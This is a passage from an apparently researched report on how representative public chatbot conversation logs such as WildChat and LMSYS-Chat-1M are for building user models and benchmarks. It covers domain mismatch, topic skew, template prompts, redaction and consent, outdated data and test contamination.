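A separate test shows more directly that user models reproduce the habits of the users they were trained on. Suh and Chang measured how well each model predicted real users' messages in all seven collections. Their measure, perplexity (PPL), is $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that Wu and Khatua used to score Reddit comments. A perplexity of 6 is equivalent to choosing among six equally likely tokens each time, so lower is better. For every collection, the best predictor was the model trained on it. The HH-RLHF model had a perplexity of 4.53 on the crowd workers in its own collection, the lowest figure in the study, but was the worst of the seven on the other collections.

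To compare two collections $A$ and $B$, the researchers calculated how much worse each model does away from home. In terms of perplexity, their formula is

$$\Delta_{AB} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{\text{PPL}(A \to B)}{\text{PPL}(B \to B)} + \ln\frac{\text{PPL}(B \to A)}{\text{PPL}(A \to A)}\right],$$

where $A \to B$ means a model trained on $A$ and tested on $B$. The published perplexities give about 0.04 for the two WildChat releases, 0.08 for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.13 for WildChat and HH-RLHF. Pairs that the classifier separates easily tend to have large gaps (the correlation is 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the base model). A developer can therefore run the classifier, which is cheap, before paying to train a user model on somebody else's users.

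This home advantage affects some of the evidence for trained user models. UserLM was trained on WildChat, and Liu et al., Mehri et al., and Gul et al. all compared it with WildChat users, though Liu et al. also included LMSYS-Chat-1M. UserLM probably resembles people more than a prompted assistant does, but part of its lead may come from resembling WildChat users specifically. That part might disappear if it were compared with a bank's customers.

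A developer can partly correct for this by using the classifier to select conversations from other collections. If the classifier gives a conversation a probability $s$ of belonging to the target group, the developer selects it with weight $s/(1-s)$, so a conversation with $s = 0.8$ has 16 times the weight of one with $s = 0.2$. For HH-RLHF, 20,000 conversations chosen this way produced a better user model than 40,000 chosen at random. The developer still needs some conversations from the target group to train the classifier, but perhaps not many, since 400 examples from each collection were enough for 65.3% accuracy in the three-way test.

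### Compared with ordinary users

Comparing public collections with one another can't show which is closest to ordinary use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) uses a better reference, Microsoft's own records of its Bing Copilot chatbot. It compares 11,905 people who used the chatbot's English version between April and September 2024 with WildChat users up to August 2024. The table shows the percentage of conversations on some subjects, by how many days people were active.

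| Subject | Bing Copilot, 1–10 days | Bing Copilot, 26 days or more | WildChat, 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Professional writing | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Shopping | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The subjects WildChat users discussed were closer to those of heavy Copilot users (Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.19) than to those of casual ones (0.28). This was true even of people who used WildChat's chatbots for only a few days. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat has too many "power users", probably because it ran on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers.

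"Power users" only roughly describes WildChat's users, though. They did over three times as much creative writing as the heaviest Copilot users, but no more professional writing than casual Copilot users. Bing Copilot is also a skewed comparison because it belongs to a search engine, and early in the study 62% of its conversations were simple factual lookups.

The companies' own figures differ just as much. Fortune (2025) reported that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 36% of Claude use. The Information reported that 73% of ChatGPT queries in June 2025 were unrelated to work, while more than half of Claude users used it for work. WildChat's 14.5% for programming is therefore too high for ChatGPT and too low for Claude. This comparison is very rough because the studies count and label things differently.

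Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says public datasets "skew toward more casual use", whereas Hicke and Tomlinson found too many serious users. Both can be right, and they probably differ because Anthropic's customers include many programmers and Bing's include many people looking up facts.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed another sample of ChatGPT use, 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that a panel of Americans had agreed to share. Health, which few dialogue benchmarks give much room, was the largest of 28 subjects, with 10.2% of conversations. (A broader count, which includes emotional support and conversations only partly about health, gives 22%.) Users asked a question in four in five of the health conversations, and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%.

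In WildChat, by contrast, users asked for text in 55.3% of conversations by August 2024, about twice the share in which they looked for information. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that the two uses were about level in ChatGPT's consumer traffic by October 2026, at around one message in five each. A benchmark that copies WildChat's proportions will therefore give much more weight to writing stories than to answering the questions most people have.

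English also accounts for at least 77% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only about a third of queries in Google's first ATLAS study, which drew on 15 million conversations in 140 languages (Nordqvist, 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI*).

Outsiders can't check any of these company studies. The AI Observatory is meant to help with this. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* explains that it combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing collections, with 5,000 users and 52 models. Longpre told Guo that no single company report gives the whole story. That's true, but combining seven collections of volunteers doesn't produce a random sample of users. If people who ask about a rash at 5 a.m. are missing from all seven, they are missing from the combined set too. The Observatory is more useful for showing how much the results differ between sources.

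The public logs are still useful. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to forecast roughly how often common failures occur in ChatGPT. But it is a mistake to treat WildChat's proportions, or its users' style, as those of people in general.

### Templates inside real logs

Real logs also contain templates. Hicke and Tomlinson noticed huge spikes in WildChat's daily traffic after August 2024 and traced them to large numbers of prompts with identical wording, for tasks such as translation or picking out names in a text. Somebody had evidently connected a program to the free chatbot. A benchmark sampled from those months without filtering would consist largely of template prompts, and nobody would know the right answers to them.

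Suh and Chang removed exact repeats of a user's text, along with conversations whose opening shared a seven-word phrase with more than 100 others. Together with a smaller filter for texts that appeared in several collections, these filters removed 46% of the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 40% of those in the first WildChat release, but only about 5% of those in ShareChat. They cut the larger WildChat release from 1.67 million English conversations to 225,000. Some of the 1.67 million were also in the first release, but the filters still removed about four fifths of the rest.

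Filters like these are necessary, but they also distort the sample. If a thousand different people open with "hello", the repeats reflect real use, yet removing exact repeats leaves only one of them. A seven-word phrase can also be a popular way to ask for something. A builder who wants realistic proportions has to distinguish a thousand people from one program that ran a thousand times, which is often impossible from the text alone.

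### Personal data and consent

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't want published. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents and prompts showing that the ChatGPT messages OpenAI's human reviewers read can include sensitive personal information. Public collections try to remove such information automatically, with very different results. Placeholders for names appear in 28.2% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, while privacy placeholders of any kind appear in only 0.8% of WildChat's first release. The likelier explanation is that WildChat's software misses many names, since its users probably don't mention people 35 times less often.

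Thorough redaction also makes real conversations look artificial, since a person wouldn't type a request for a cover letter for "NAME_1". When Suh and Chang put the placeholders back, their classifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.7%, and a model under test could use the same clue to recognise a benchmark.

Removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists WildChat among the resources an intruder might use to identify the people behind other published data. An intruder could also group WildChat's conversations by scrambled IP address, as Hicke and Tomlinson did.

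Anthropic has let outside researchers study conversations without releasing them. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations for each organization. Claude read the conversations and answered the questions, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of large groups of conversations. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic warns that Claude's descriptions can overstate problems, particularly when a question requires it to find a fault in every conversation. Benchmark builders can learn from the totals how common a request is, but not how people word it.

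An alternative is to ask users for their logs. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) proposed that AI companies let users donate their chat histories to research. The Rutgers panel shows that tens of thousands of people will agree to share. But Rutgers, too, publishes only totals, so benchmark builders can't yet read the samples that look closest to ordinary use.

People can also withdraw consent after sharing a conversation. Anyone who downloads *sharetrawl*, which extends ShareChat to 244,484 publicly shared conversations, must delete a conversation if the maintainers report that it has been removed. This is fair to the people who wrote the conversations, many of whom did not expect them to be used in a benchmark when they shared a link. But a test built on the collection may lose items over time, and old and new scores would then be based on different sets of questions.

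### Old conversations, used more than once

By December 2026, the newest conversations in WildChat and ShareChat are more than a year old, but researchers still use them. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) conclude that AI produces the surface of cooperative conversation without adapting to its partner as people do. All their evidence about AI comes from WildChat. Of the conversations they used, 34.9% were with GPT-3.5, and the newest model they list is GPT-4.1 Mini. They kept only conversations of at least seven turns, 15,881 out of about a million. Some of their results differ between older and newer models, so the rest may not apply to the assistants of late 2026.

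Simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Bing Copilot conversations over about six months. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals barely changed their habits, and that the drop came mainly from newcomers using it differently from earlier users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) similarly describes a user base that has spread well beyond early adopters. An old log therefore goes out of date even if everyone in it still behaves the same way, because it leaves out the people who arrived later.

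Reusing public logs creates a different problem, because a model may have been trained on the same conversations used to test it. WildChat supplies test items for ExpectBench and AlpsBench and training data for UserLM, and developers trained the chatbot Vicuna on ShareGPT. ExpectBench takes its marking criteria from what users went on to ask for, so the log contains the criteria too. A model that had memorized the job applicant's conversation could include the joke the applicant later asked for.

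Lin and colleagues held WildBench's test items back from the public log, but this helps only if the same text doesn't appear elsewhere. Suh and Chang had to screen for user messages that appeared in more than one collection. Test items could leak into training through such overlaps, but the overlaps don't show how much this has raised any model's score.
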